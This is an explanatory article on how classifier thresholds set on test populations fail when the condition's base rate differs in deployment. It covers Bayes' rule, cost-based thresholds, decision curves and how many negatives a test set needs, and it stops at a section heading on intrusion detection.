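# Base-rate shift between testing and deployment: setting and correcting thresholds for high-stakes classifiers

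## Why a threshold that passed its test can fail in use

A binary classifier sorts cases into those that have some condition and those that do not, such as a tumour in a patient, a weapon in a suitcase or a threat in an online post. In most classifiers, a model, a laboratory assay or a questionnaire gives each case a score, which is higher the more likely the case is to have the condition. The user then flags the cases that score above a threshold. Developers choose this threshold using a test population, a collection of cases whose true status they already know.

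Base-rate shift occurs when the condition is more or less common in use than it was in the test population. Even if the classifier separates cases with the condition from those without it as well as before, the threshold can produce far too many false alarms or miss far too many cases.

### Counting the outcomes

A case that has the condition is a *positive* and a case that lacks it is a *negative*, whatever its score. The *base rate*, which doctors call prevalence, is the share of positives in a population. Once a threshold is set, each case is a *true positive* (a positive above the threshold), a *miss* (a positive below it), a *false alarm* (a negative above it) or a *true negative* (a negative below it).

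*Sensitivity* is the share of positives that land above the threshold, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of negatives that do. Medical papers usually give specificity, which is one minus the false-positive rate. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. Swets, Dawes and Monahan describe the standard curve for showing this trade-off, in which a program steps through the thresholds and plots the percentage of true positives against the percentage of false positives. The more accurate the classifier, they explain, the more sharply the curve bends. The curve doesn't depend on the base rate, because each axis counts within one class only. Doubling the number of negatives in the test set would leave it unchanged, apart from sampling noise.

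Someone who has to act on a flag usually wants to know how likely the flagged case is to be a positive. This is *precision* (positive predictive value, in medicine), the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, and it depends on both classes. The table shows the results for 100,000 cases at each of four base rates, using a test with a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%.

| Base rate | True positives | Misses | False alarms | True negatives | Precision |
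|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 47,500 | 95% |
| 10% | 9,500 | 500 | 4,500 | 85,500 | 68% |
| 1% | 950 | 50 | 4,950 | 94,050 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 5 | 4,995 | 94,905 | 1.9% |

At a base rate of 1%, the test still catches 95% of positives, but there are only 1,000 of them, while 5% of the 99,000 negatives produce 4,950 false alarms. At 0.1%, someone reviewing the flags sees about 53 false alarms for each real case. Overall accuracy is 95% in every row, so anyone who monitors only accuracy gets no warning.

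### Precision from Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives precision for any base rate. Write y = 1 for a positive. The probability that a flagged case is positive equals the probability of a flag among positives, times the base rate, divided by the overall probability of a flag:

P(y = 1 | flag) = P(flag | y = 1) × P(y = 1) / P(flag)

Flags come from positives and from negatives, so the denominator splits into two terms:

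precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

For the 1% row this is 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0495), or 0.16.

The same rule is quicker to use in odds, and the odds form makes it plainer where the trouble comes from. Odds are a probability divided by its complement, so a base rate of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. In this form

odds that a flagged case is positive = odds before the test × (sensitivity / false-positive rate)

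The last factor is the *likelihood ratio* of a flag, the number of times more probable a flag is among positives than among negatives. Here it is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. The classifier contributes only this ratio, which multiplies the population's starting odds. Even odds become 19 to 1, odds of 1 to 99 become 19 to 99, and odds of 1 to 999 become 19 to 999. Below a base rate of 5%, where the starting odds are 1 to 19, a flag is more likely to be wrong than right. To restore 95% precision at a base rate of 0.1%, the classifier would need a likelihood ratio of about 19,000. At the same sensitivity, that means one false alarm in every 20,000 negatives instead of one in 20.

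The precision of less accurate tests also falls with the base rate, and it starts lower. In *Base Rates and Bayes’ Theorem*, Vrieze (2016) applies a test with 87.5% sensitivity and a 10% false-positive rate in two imaginary clinics. Its precision is 74% where a quarter of the patients have the disease and 8% where one in a hundred does. A common teaching problem about breast cancer screening, repeated in *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case*, has a base rate of 1%, a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 9.6%, which give a precision of 7.8%.

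Even people learning to build classifiers get this arithmetic wrong. In *Base rate neglect in computer science education*, Mike and Hazzan (2022) asked learners in introductory machine-learning courses about a detector that never misses a photo of a lion but also flags 5% of photos without one. The detector runs on a collection in which one photo in 1,000 shows a lion, so the chance that a flagged photo shows a lion is about 2%. In the first round, 39% of 98 learners chose this answer from a list of options, while 32% chose the most common wrong answer, 95%. That would be the correct precision if half the photos showed lions. Some of those learners may simply have subtracted 5 from 100, but they still applied the figure for a balanced test set to a collection where lions are rare.

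Stating the numbers as frequencies ("5 out of 100") helps somewhat. In a second round of 153 learners, 50% answered the lion question correctly, and 58% correctly answered a matching question that gave the same numbers as frequencies.

### Why test sets hold so many positives

This matters mainly because test populations often differ, for sensible reasons, from the populations in which people use classifiers.

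Labelling a test set is expensive because someone has to establish the true status of every case, by biopsy, by opening the suitcase or by having an expert read the post. At a base rate of 0.1%, a random sample of 10,000 cases would hold about ten positives, so one more miss would lower the measured sensitivity by about ten percentage points. Getting 500 positives from a random sample would take about half a million labels. Developers therefore collect positives from sources such as archives and case registers, and add a convenient number of negatives.

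Researchers sometimes create the positive cases themselves. *The effect of coaching on the simulated malingering of memory impairment* tested whether a memory test can detect people who fake brain injury. The experimenters told 90 of their 156 participants to fake it, which set the base rate at 57.7%. At one cut-off, the test had a sensitivity of 20%, a false-positive rate of 5% and a precision of 84% in this group. The study reports the base rate alongside the precision, which is good practice. But a clinician who expected 84% precision in a practice where one patient in twenty was faking would be badly misled, since Bayes' rule puts the precision there at about 17%.

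Recruitment has a similar effect unintentionally. Trials of diagnostic tests often enrol patients whom another doctor has already referred, and these patients are more likely to have the condition than people who were not referred. *Clinical Reasoning*, a paper on assessment in psychology, points out that many psychologists work in settings where almost every client arrives with a problem, which makes it easy to forget what is typical in the general population.

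The drop in precision outside the clinic can be large. *The Ability of the Hopkins Symptom Checklist-5 to Identify Generalized Anxiety Disorder* tested a short questionnaire for anxiety and depression in the general population. Sensitivity and specificity were high, but of every 100 people, 16 scored above the cut-off and only about 3 of them had a diagnosis of either disorder, a precision of 21%. The study therefore warns against reading a rise in the number of people above the cut-off as a rise in the disorders.

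### Prior shift

The change at issue has a formal definition. Let x stand for everything the classifier takes in about a case, and y for the class to which the case truly belongs. *Prior shift* is a difference between the test population and the population in use such that

P_test(y) ≠ P_use(y), while P_test(x | y) = P_use(x | y)

In a base-rate shift, positives become rarer or more common, but the positives and negatives are each of the same kind as before. This is also called label shift or prevalence shift.

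Because the score depends only on x, the equality on the right means that the distribution of scores within each class stays the same, and so do the sensitivity and false-positive rate at every threshold. Vrieze relies on this in the example of the two clinics, where both rates carry over from one clinic to the other. But P(y | x), the probability that a case with given features is positive, changes with the base rate. Suppose a score is nine times as common among positives as among negatives. In a test set with equal numbers of each, a case with that score has a 90% chance of being positive. At a base rate of 1%, its chance is about 8%. A developer who set the threshold at that score because 90% was good enough chose it for the test set's base rate, which no longer applies.

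Prior shift differs from *covariate shift*, in which the mix of inputs P(x) changes but P(y | x) stays the same, as when a clinic starts to see older patients but the risk at each age is unchanged. It also differs from *concept shift*, in which the relationship between the features and the condition changes, as when a new strain of a disease causes different symptoms. Real populations seldom change in only one of these ways, and the features typical of each class may change along with the class's share of the population. But prior shift is the case in which the damage can be predicted from the base rate alone.

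### Meehl and Rosen's warning

Clinical psychologists faced this problem decades before machine learning was widely used. In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, Meehl and Rosen (1955) discussed the questionnaires and cut-off scores that psychologists used to help decide on patients' diagnosis and treatment. They considered a test efficient only if it led to more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. They found that most tests in the literature were difficult or impossible to judge by that standard because "base rates are virtually never reported."

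A test can be more accurate than calling everybody healthy during validation, but less accurate in use. If half the validation group has the condition, calling everybody healthy is right 50% of the time, so a test that is right 80% of the time looks like a large gain. Suppose the same test, still right for 80% of people in each class, is then used where 5% of people have the condition. Calling everybody healthy is now right 95% of the time, so the test gives four times as many wrong answers, even though its accuracy in each class has not changed.

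Published figures for a real instrument show the same reversal. The MMPI is a long personality questionnaire, and clinicians treat a high score on its F scale as a sign that the person may be exaggerating symptoms. Vrieze tabulates how two cut-offs on that scale perform at two base rates:

| Base rate | Cut-off on F | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision | Correct with the test | Correct from the base rate alone |
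|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 90 | 100% | 68% | 72% | 82% | 55% |
| 45% | 100 | 97% | 80% | 80% | 88% | 55% |
| 16% | 90 | 100% | 68% | 38% | 74% | 84% |
| 16% | 100 | 100% | 81% | 50% | 84% | 84% |

In the nearly even group, both cut-offs beat the base rate by a wide margin. At a base rate of 16%, the cut-off of 90 does worse than flagging nobody, and the cut-off of 100 only matches it. Sensitivity and specificity barely change between the two halves of the table. A base rate of 16% is not especially low, since many conditions that screeners look for are a hundred times rarer.

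Meehl and Rosen's standard is weak in that it counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. At the 16% base rate, the test caught every positive, whereas flagging nobody catches none, so a clinician who considers a miss much worse than a false alarm could reasonably keep using the test. The choice of threshold therefore has to account for how bad each error is. But this doesn't excuse a developer who never checked the base rate, because the balance between misses and false alarms depends on it however they are weighted.

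Meehl and Rosen also noticed a habit behind the mistake. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, they saw that their colleagues tended to treat the probability of a sign given a diagnosis as the probability of the diagnosis given the sign, which amounts to reading sensitivity as precision. The two can be equal in a balanced group, as in the first row of the table of counts, and then the confusion causes no error. Westbury (2010), in *Bayes’ Rule for Clinicians*, writes out the algebraic proofs that Meehl and Rosen's 1955 paper only alludes to.

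### When the condition becomes commoner

A threshold can fail when the condition is more common in use than it was in testing, because a larger share of the cases the classifier clears are then missed positives. These misses are harder to notice than the false alarms that come with a rare condition, and most discussions of base rates cover only the false alarms.

Suppose the developers of the test in the table of counts expect a base rate of 0.1% and consider 4,995 false alarms per 100,000 cases too many. They raise the threshold until the false-positive rate is 0.1%, which lowers the sensitivity to 58%. This trade-off is defensible at the expected base rate. The stricter threshold flags 58 of the 100 positives and about 100 negatives, so its precision is 37%. Returning to the looser threshold would catch 37 more positives but add about 4,900 false alarms, or about 132 for each extra positive.

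If the base rate rises to 10%, as it might for an infection during an epidemic, the same strict threshold still catches 58% of positives, but there are now 10,000 of them, so it misses 4,200. The looser threshold would miss only 500. It would catch 3,700 more positives and raise about 4,400 more false alarms, or 1.2 for each extra positive, far fewer than before. Hardly anyone who accepted the strict threshold's misses to avoid so many false alarms would accept them now, even though neither the classifier nor its threshold has changed.

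The staff who handle flagged cases would see no sign of this problem. Precision under the strict threshold has risen from 37% to 98%, so nearly every case they receive is a real positive, and the system appears to be working better than ever. The 4,200 missed positives are among the unflagged cases, which nobody examines. About one in 22 unflagged cases is now a positive, compared with about one in 2,400 before the base rate rose.

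## Turning the costs of errors into a threshold

The developers in the last example would not accept 132 false alarms to catch one more positive, but almost anyone would accept 1.2. One miss is therefore as bad as some number of false alarms between those two figures, and once someone has chosen that number, even roughly, they can calculate the best threshold from it.

### The cost matrix

Each of the four outcomes has a cost:

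| | Case is negative | Case is positive |
|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | cost of a true negative | cost of a miss |
| Flagged | cost of a false alarm | cost of a true positive |

The costs need not be money. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, also allows wasted time or the severity of an illness.

Suppose a case has probability p of being positive. If the user flags it, the expected cost is p times the cost of a true positive plus (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. If not, it is p times the cost of a miss plus (1 − p) times the cost of a true negative. Flagging is cheaper when

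(1 − p) × (false alarm − true negative) < p × (miss − true positive)

Only the difference within each column matters. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, therefore subtract the cost of the correct decision from each column. Correct decisions then cost nothing, and each error costs whatever it adds to the cost of getting the same case right. The two choices break even when (1 − p) × false-alarm cost = p × miss cost, which gives the *action probability*:

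action probability = false-alarm cost / (false-alarm cost + miss cost)

If a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm (a *cost ratio* of 20), the action probability is 1/21, or 4.8%. The user should therefore flag even a case that is 95% likely to be negative.

Costs can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's example of credit card fraud, the bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent purchase and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. It loses the whole amount if it approves a fraudulent purchase and earns 2% of the amount if it approves a legitimate one. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 purchase when the chance of fraud exceeds about 15%, and a $2,000 purchase when it exceeds about 3%.

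Elkan requires an error to cost more than the correct decision on the same case. If false alarms cost no more than true negatives, while misses still cost more than true positives, the best policy is to flag everybody. Managers who call false alarms harmless are therefore committed to flagging everybody, which doesn't require a classifier. If misses cost no more than true positives, but false alarms cost more than true negatives, the best policy is to flag nobody.

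Costs also need to be measured from a common baseline, and Elkan found that those in a well-known cost matrix are not. The matrix comes with the German credit dataset of loan applications, where positives are customers who would default and flagging means refusing the loan. It assigns a cost of 5 to lending to a defaulter, 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to both correct decisions. But refusing a loan leaves the bank's cash unchanged whoever the applicant is, so both entries for refusal should be equal. The 1 is a forgone profit, measured from where the bank would have been had it lent, while the 5 is measured from where it was before deciding.

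Elkan tests the cost matrix on two sets of four customers. If the bank has one customer of each type, it gains 1 and loses 5, for a net loss of 4. If it lends to four good customers, it gains 4. The two outcomes differ by 8, but the matrix gives total costs of 6 and 0, a difference of only 6.

This mistake does not move the threshold. A consistent matrix, with 0 for both refusals, −1 for a good loan and 5 for a bad one, gives the same threshold of 1/6 (17%), because the two matrices differ only by a constant in the good customers' column. The constant does distort comparisons between populations, since it is added once for each good customer, and Elkan's two scenarios have two and four good customers. The same distortion affects comparisons of total cost before and after a base-rate shift. A bank that counted the profit twice, as a gain from lending and as a cost of refusing, would set the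 threshold at 29% instead of 17%. Elkan recommends recording every outcome as a gain or loss from the position before the decision, which helps prevent both mistakes.

### The same rule for scores

To apply the action probability to raw scores, the user has to know which score corresponds to it. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a case is positive are the population's odds times the likelihood ratio of that exact score, not of a flag in general. In odds, the action probability is 1 to the cost ratio. The user should therefore flag a case when

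likelihood ratio of its score > (negatives / positives) / cost ratio

Swets, Dawes and Monahan, in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, credit the rule to a 1954 paper on detecting electronic signals. They also note that the likelihood ratio at a threshold equals the slope, at that point, of the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate.

The base rate appears in this rule but not in the formula for the action probability. When a condition becomes rarer, the probability that justifies a flag stays at 4.8%, but a case needs a higher score to reach it. Ling and Sheng observe that base rates and costs are interchangeable here. Halving the odds of being positive moves the score threshold by the same amount as halving the cost of a miss.

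If a classifier's probabilities are right only for the base rate of its test set, a 4.8% threshold becomes wrong when the base rate changes, just as a fixed score threshold does. Elkan gives a formula for converting such probabilities to a new base rate. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) add in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that a model needs to be calibrated only at the action probability if the base rate is fixed, but across a range of probabilities if the base rate is uncertain.

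Developers who don't trust their model's probabilities can try every threshold on labelled data and keep the one with the lowest total error cost. This works even when the scores only rank cases correctly. But the chosen threshold depends on the base rate of the labelled data, and developers can't tell that from the threshold alone.

### The running example

The running example from here on is a classifier whose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 for negatives and 2 for positives. A miss costs 20 and a false alarm costs 1. The likelihood ratio of a score s is then e^(2s − 2), which is 1 at a score of 1 and grows about 7.4-fold with each further point. Solving for the threshold gives

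threshold = 1 + ½ ln[(negatives / positives) / cost ratio]

In a test set with a base rate of 50%, the required likelihood ratio is 1/20 and the threshold is about −0.5. This is below the average score of a negative, which is reasonable when half the cases are positive and a miss is much worse than a false alarm. At a base rate of 1%, the required ratio is 99/20, or 4.95, and the threshold is 1.8. The table gives the results per 10,000 cases at the 1% base rate, in units of one false alarm.

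| Policy | False alarms | Misses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everybody | 9,900 | 0 | 9,900 |
| Threshold −0.5, tuned at 50% | 6,838 | 0.6 | about 6,850 |
| Flag nobody | 0 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Threshold 1.8, correct at 1% | 356 | 42 | about 1,200 |

With the old threshold, the total cost of errors is more than three times what it would be with the classifier switched off. With the right threshold, it is 40% lower than with the classifier off, although the classifier misses 42 of the 100 positives. Lowering the threshold to catch more of them would increase the total cost, because each further positive caught would add more than 20 false alarms, and a miss is only 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

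The opposite mistake is worse in absolute terms. Keeping the threshold at 1.8 when the base rate is 50% results in an error cost of about 42,200 per 10,000 cases, compared with 4,080 for the threshold of −0.5.

### Average precision and the marginal case

At the threshold of 1.8, 14% of flagged cases are positive. This precision should be higher than the 4.8% action probability set by the error costs, because it averages over every case above the threshold, including those with very high scores. The action probability applies to the marginal case, which only just qualifies for a flag.

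With the correct threshold for each base rate, a case exactly at the threshold has a 4.8% chance of being positive in both populations, but precision is 59% where half the cases are positive and 14% where 1% are. A manager who saw precision fall and raised the threshold until it recovered would be replacing a correct threshold with a wrong one.

Researchers who study police searches call this problem infra-marginality. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) describes hypothetical officers who search any driver with at least a 10% chance of carrying contraband. White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance, and black drivers either a 1% or a 50% chance. Searches therefore find contraband 75% of the time for white drivers and 50% of the time for black drivers, although the officers apply the same threshold to everyone.

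The same authors fitted a model to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina to estimate the search thresholds. Searches of white and black drivers found contraband at similar rates (32% and 29%), but the estimated threshold was 15% for white drivers and 7% for black drivers. In Raleigh, searches of black drivers found contraband more often than searches of white drivers (16% against 13%), even though the estimated threshold was lower for black drivers (6% against 9%). The exact figures deserve some caution because the model assumes a particular shape for the spread of risk among drivers, but the results show that success rates alone are not enough to determine a threshold.

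### Fixed rates and fixed capacity

Many organisations never state a cost ratio. They fix something easier to measure, such as a maximum false-positive rate, a minimum sensitivity or the number of cases their staff can review. In the running example, at a base rate of 1%, a false-positive rate of 3.6%, a sensitivity of 58% or a capacity of 414 reviews per 10,000 cases would each give the same threshold as the cost-based rule. The table shows each rule's threshold, followed by the cost per 10,000 cases if the base rate changes. The costs are comparable within a column but not between columns.

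| Rule | Base rate 0.1% | Base rate 1% | Base rate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-based threshold | 2.96; cost 180 | 1.80; cost 1,200 | 0.60; cost 4,080 |
| Fixed false-positive rate | 1.80; cost 440 | 1.80; cost 1,200 | 1.80; cost 8,740 |
| Fixed sensitivity | 1.80; cost 440 | 1.80; cost 1,200 | 1.80; cost 8,740 |
| Fixed review capacity | 1.74; cost 490 | 1.80; cost 1,200 | 2.41; cost 13,240 |
| Flag nobody | cost 200 | cost 2,000 | cost 20,000 |

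Under prior shift, holding the false-positive rate fixed gives the same results as holding sensitivity fixed, because both leave the score threshold unchanged. If an organisation checks its sensitivity every month and finds it steady at 58%, it still doesn't know whether 58% is the right level.

A threshold set by fixed review capacity moves in the wrong direction when the base rate changes. If positives become more common, they fill the queue, so the threshold has to rise when it should fall. If they become rarer, the threshold drops and staff spend their time reviewing negatives.

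Sometimes capacity really is fixed. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes decisions that a user can make independently from those tied together by a quota, such as the allocation of intensive-care beds. With a true quota, the best anyone can do is take the cases with the highest scores. The error costs still show what more capacity would be worth. At a base rate of 10%, the first case turned away in the running example has a 65% chance of being positive. Reviewing it would save nearly 13 units on average, so extra staff are worth adding unless a review costs more than that on top of the ordinary cost of a false alarm.

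### Finding the cost ratio

Medicine has the longest experience of getting people to state these numbers. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds on the probability of disease from the benefits and risks of a treatment and the reliability and risks of a test. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, test between the two, and treat without testing above the upper one.

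For the test with 95% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate from the table of counts, the cost ratio of 20 gives a lower threshold of 0.26% and an upper one of 49%, assuming the test itself is harmless. When the base rate is below 0.26%, even a patient who tests positive has less than the 4.8% chance of disease that would justify treatment, and when it is above 49%, even a patient who tests negative has more than that. A large enough shift in the base rate can therefore make a test pointless at any cut-off its users might consider. Any risk from the test itself narrows the range of base rates in which it is useful.

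Sometimes the ratio comes from data on outcomes. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, by Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), describes a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes a serious side effect in 1% of patients. If the two harms are equally bad, the benefit and harm of treatment are equal for a patient whose risk is 10%, since a tenth of that is 1%. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the action probability would be 5%. When treatment improves, missing a case does more harm, so the threshold should fall regardless of what happens to the base rate.

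More often, someone has to ask experts how they weigh the two errors. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers, and diagnostic tests* (2016) suggests asking a urologist how many men they would biopsy to find one dangerous prostate cancer. An answer of ten means accepting nine unnecessary biopsies for each cancer found, which gives a cost ratio of 9 and an action probability of 10%.

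The question should ask about ten men who all have the same risk, not the last ten men through the clinic, because otherwise people may answer it in terms of average precision. In the running example at a base rate of 1%, one flag in ten is a true positive when the threshold is 1.54. A case exactly at that threshold has only a 2.9% chance of being positive, which corresponds to a cost ratio of 33. Someone who meant a ratio of 9 but set the threshold by average precision would be applying a ratio nearly four times the one they intended.

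Doctors and patients also disagree about the ratio. *Decision curve analysis*, a method that Vickers and Elkin (2006) introduced, deals with this by comparing policies over a range of action probabilities. The urologist quoted in the 2016 paper puts the range for prostate biopsy at 5% to 20%. The lower limit is roughly the prevalence of dangerous cancer among 70-year-olds and slightly above the 4% risk of infection from the biopsy. At the upper limit, the urologist can't imagine many patients refusing. For each action probability in the range, the analyst computes

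net benefit = true positives per case − false alarms per case × (action probability / (1 − action probability))

In the paper's example, 25 of 100 men have a dangerous cancer. A blood marker flags 72 of the 100, including 22 of the 25 with cancer. At an action probability of 10%, biopsying everyone has a net benefit of 16.7 true positives per 100 men, slightly more than the 16.4 from biopsying only the men the marker flags. Using the marker becomes the better policy at action probabilities above about 11%.

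That verdict depends on the base rate, which a decision curve takes from the study that produced it. Suppose the marker's sensitivity (88%) and false-positive rate (67%) stay the same in a group where only 10% of men have a dangerous cancer. At the same action probability, biopsying everyone now has a net benefit of zero, while using the marker has a net benefit of 2.1 per 100 men. The change in base rate has reversed the recommendation, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

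The cost ratio does not have to be precise, but using the right base rate matters much more. In the running example, where the true ratio is 20 and the base rate is 1%, setting the threshold for a ratio of 10 raises the total cost by only 6%, and setting it for 40 raises it by 9%. Using the threshold from the half-positive test set multiplies the cost by almost six.

### Harms that resist pricing

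Many people object to weighing the costs of different errors against each other. They say that a death and a needless search cannot be measured on the same scale, and that an official who writes down an exchange rate between them has already done something wrong. The losses also fall on different people, so a gain to one does not compensate another. And the law forbids some trades outright, especially in military targeting.

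The usual reply is that refusing to name a ratio does not avoid having one. However accurate an algorithm for assessing airline passengers may be, CREATE (2022), a research centre on terrorism risk at the University of Southern California, points out that dangerous and harmless people will overlap on its scale. Someone has to draw a line, and any line implies a ratio:

implied cost ratio = (negatives / positives) / likelihood ratio at the threshold

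At a base rate of 1%, keeping the running example's threshold of −0.5 amounts to treating one miss as being as bad as 1,980 false alarms, a ratio that probably nobody who kept the threshold would defend.

Blood tests for HIV show how much implied ratios can vary. Swets (1992), in *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics*, used them to argue that many fields did not appreciate even the idea of adjusting a threshold to the situation. Manufacturers set the cut-offs for screening donated blood, and laboratories kept them when they began diagnosing people. According to Swets and colleagues, laboratories applied the same cut-offs to groups with infection rates from 30 per 100,000 among low-risk donors to 45,000 per 100,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. If false positives and false negatives had equal costs, the likelihood ratio required for a positive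 result would range from about 3,000 for the donors to nearly 1 for the clinic visitors.

One of these tests operated at a likelihood ratio of 0.40. If that figure held in both groups, the cut-off implied that one missed infection was as bad as about 8,300 false alarms among low-risk donors and about 3 among the clinic visitors. The first number may be defensible for donated blood, since discarding a clean pint does little harm and transfusing an infected one is disastrous. The second is hard to justify, and Swets and colleagues found no published rationale for any of the cut-offs.

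When nobody sets a ratio, individual staff apply their own. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and had more than 100 technicians inspect them for cracks with each of two imaging methods. The technicians' false-positive rates ran from zero to almost 100%. Some of that spread reflects differences in skill, but Swets and colleagues conclude that nobody was controlling the thresholds.

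Conventional defaults also imply a cost ratio. Choosing the threshold with the highest accuracy treats both errors as equally bad, which puts the action probability at 50%. Flores, Schiff and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them. Ling and Sheng mention another convention for cases where the costs are unknown, which sets the cost ratio equal to the number of negatives per positive. The base rate then cancels out of the rule, so the threshold stays the same only because the assumed cost ratio changes with the base rate. When the base rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, a miss goes from being treated as 99 times as bad as a false alarm to 999 times as bad.

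Even officials who discuss costs can choose the wrong number. Berk, Sherman and colleagues (2009) studied cases from Philadelphia's probation department in *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees*. The department judged a killing that the forecast missed to be worse than needless intensive supervision. According to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Policy Digest*, it was therefore willing to accept more false positives than false negatives. The direction is right, but a ratio of error counts differs from a cost ratio because it also depends on the base rate. In the running example, where a miss always costs 20, the correct thresholds produce 8 false alarms per miss at a base rate of 1% and about 110 at a base rate of 50%. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), who write about the role of values in deciding how much evidence is enough, likewise conclude that nobody can set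 such thresholds without information about base rates.

The reply only partly answers the objection. An implied ratio exposes inconsistency, but it cannot show that trading one person's harm against another's is acceptable. Someone may hold that an innocent person's chance of a false alarm should not depend on how many other people are guilty. Under the cost-based rule, that chance rises from 3.6% to 27% when the base rate in the running example goes from 1% to 10%. A fixed false-positive rate prevents this increase, but it leads to about 340 more misses per 10,000 cases, which harm other people. Anyone who defends the fixed rate has to be willing to defend those misses too.

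## Designing a test whose results carry over to a rarer condition

Calculating the thresholds so far required knowing the sensitivity and false-positive rate at every score. In the running example, a formula supplies them. For a real classifier, developers have to measure them, usually on a test set with a much higher base rate than the population in use. The results they record from that test determine whether anyone can move the threshold later.

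The best record of a test is a list of every case with its score, its true status and how it came into the test set. Anyone can use that list to calculate the sensitivity and false positive rate at any threshold, which they can't do from accuracy, precision and sensitivity reported at a single threshold. If the list can't be shared for privacy reasons, a table of how many positives and how many negatives score above each possible threshold is nearly as good. The developers should also state the test set's base rate, where they found the positives and negatives, and confidence intervals for the sensitivity and false positive rate.

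Raw counts also let readers work out what a paper means by terms that are used inconsistently. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found papers on network intrusions that define the "false alarm rate" as the share of negatives flagged, the share of flags that are wrong, or the share of positives missed. The first two can be equal in a balanced test set, but they differ widely when the condition is rare.

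### How many negatives a rare condition demands

Suppose one case in 10,000 is positive, the classifier catches 90% of positives, and its users want half of the cases it flags to be positive. A million cases contain 100 positives, of which the classifier flags 90. It can therefore raise only 90 false alarms among the 999,900 negatives, a false-positive rate of about 0.00009, or one in 11,000.

A test set of 500 positives and 500 negatives has too few negatives to show that the false-alarm rate is low enough. A single false alarm among the negatives gives a measured rate of 0.2%, which would mean a precision of about 4% in deployment. Even a test with no false alarms proves little, because a classifier whose true rate is much too high could easily produce none in 500 negatives by chance.

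The *rule of three* says how much a clean result proves. If the real false-positive rate is f, the chance of no false alarms in n independent negatives is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for f gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

upper 95% limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a test on n cases produces no errors, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate at about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who have yet to see a particular complication. According to NIST (2015), the US standards institute, the approximation works from about 30 cases, and the 3 becomes 4.6 for 99% confidence. To show with 95% confidence that a false-positive rate is below 0.00009, a developer needs to test about 33,000 representative negatives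 and get no false alarms.

A classifier that is only just good enough has a 5% chance of passing this test, which allows no false alarms. Larger tests that allow a few false alarms pass good classifiers more often. Passing the test in any row of the table gives 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below 0.00009, and the last column shows how often a classifier with half that rate would pass.

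| False alarms allowed | Negatives needed | Chance of passing at half the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33,300 | 22% |
| 1 | 52,700 | 31% |
| 5 | 116,800 | 57% |
| 10 | 188,500 | 77% |

Measuring the false-positive rate takes even more negatives than setting an upper limit on it. Under the *rule of 30*, which NIST traces to Doddington and colleagues (2000), 30 observed errors give 90% confidence that the measured rate is within 30% of the true rate. At a rate of 0.00009, that requires about 333,000 negatives. All these figures assume independent cases. If 333 suitcases are each scanned 100 times, the resulting 33,300 images are equivalent to much closer to 333 independent negatives than to 33,300.

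The test needs far fewer positives than negatives. With 200 positives and a measured sensitivity of 90%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 86% to 94%, which moves precision in this example only between 49% and 51%. Tripling the false-positive rate would lower precision to 25%, and cutting it to a third would raise precision to 75%. *Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation* (Metz, 1979) reports that experimenters customarily use roughly equal numbers of positives and negatives, because they usually care equally about both rates. For a rare condition, this leaves the false-positive rate poorly measured, even though it affects precision more. Positives still matter for estimating how many cases the classifier will miss.

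Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000), in *The First Positive*, analyze a new screening test that had returned no positives in 13,000 newborns before it came back positive for Casey, the daughter of one of the three. The disorder affected perhaps 1 baby in 250,000. Assuming a false-positive rate of zero gives a precision of 100%, while using the rule of three's upper limit of 3 in 13,000 gives 1.7%. Sensitivity has little effect on precision here. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 13,000, lowering sensitivity from 100% to 90% reduces precision from 4.9% to 4.5%.

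To get a single figure, Smith and colleagues started from a prior estimate of the false-positive rate, equivalent to about one false alarm in 1,000 earlier tests, and updated it with the 13,000 clean results. The expected false-positive rate became 1 in 14,000 and the precision 5.3%. This is more useful to a parent than a range from 1.7% to 100%, but it depends heavily on the prior. Two other priors they tried imply a precision of about 1% and 11%. Casey turned out to be healthy.

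### Axelsson's intrusion detector

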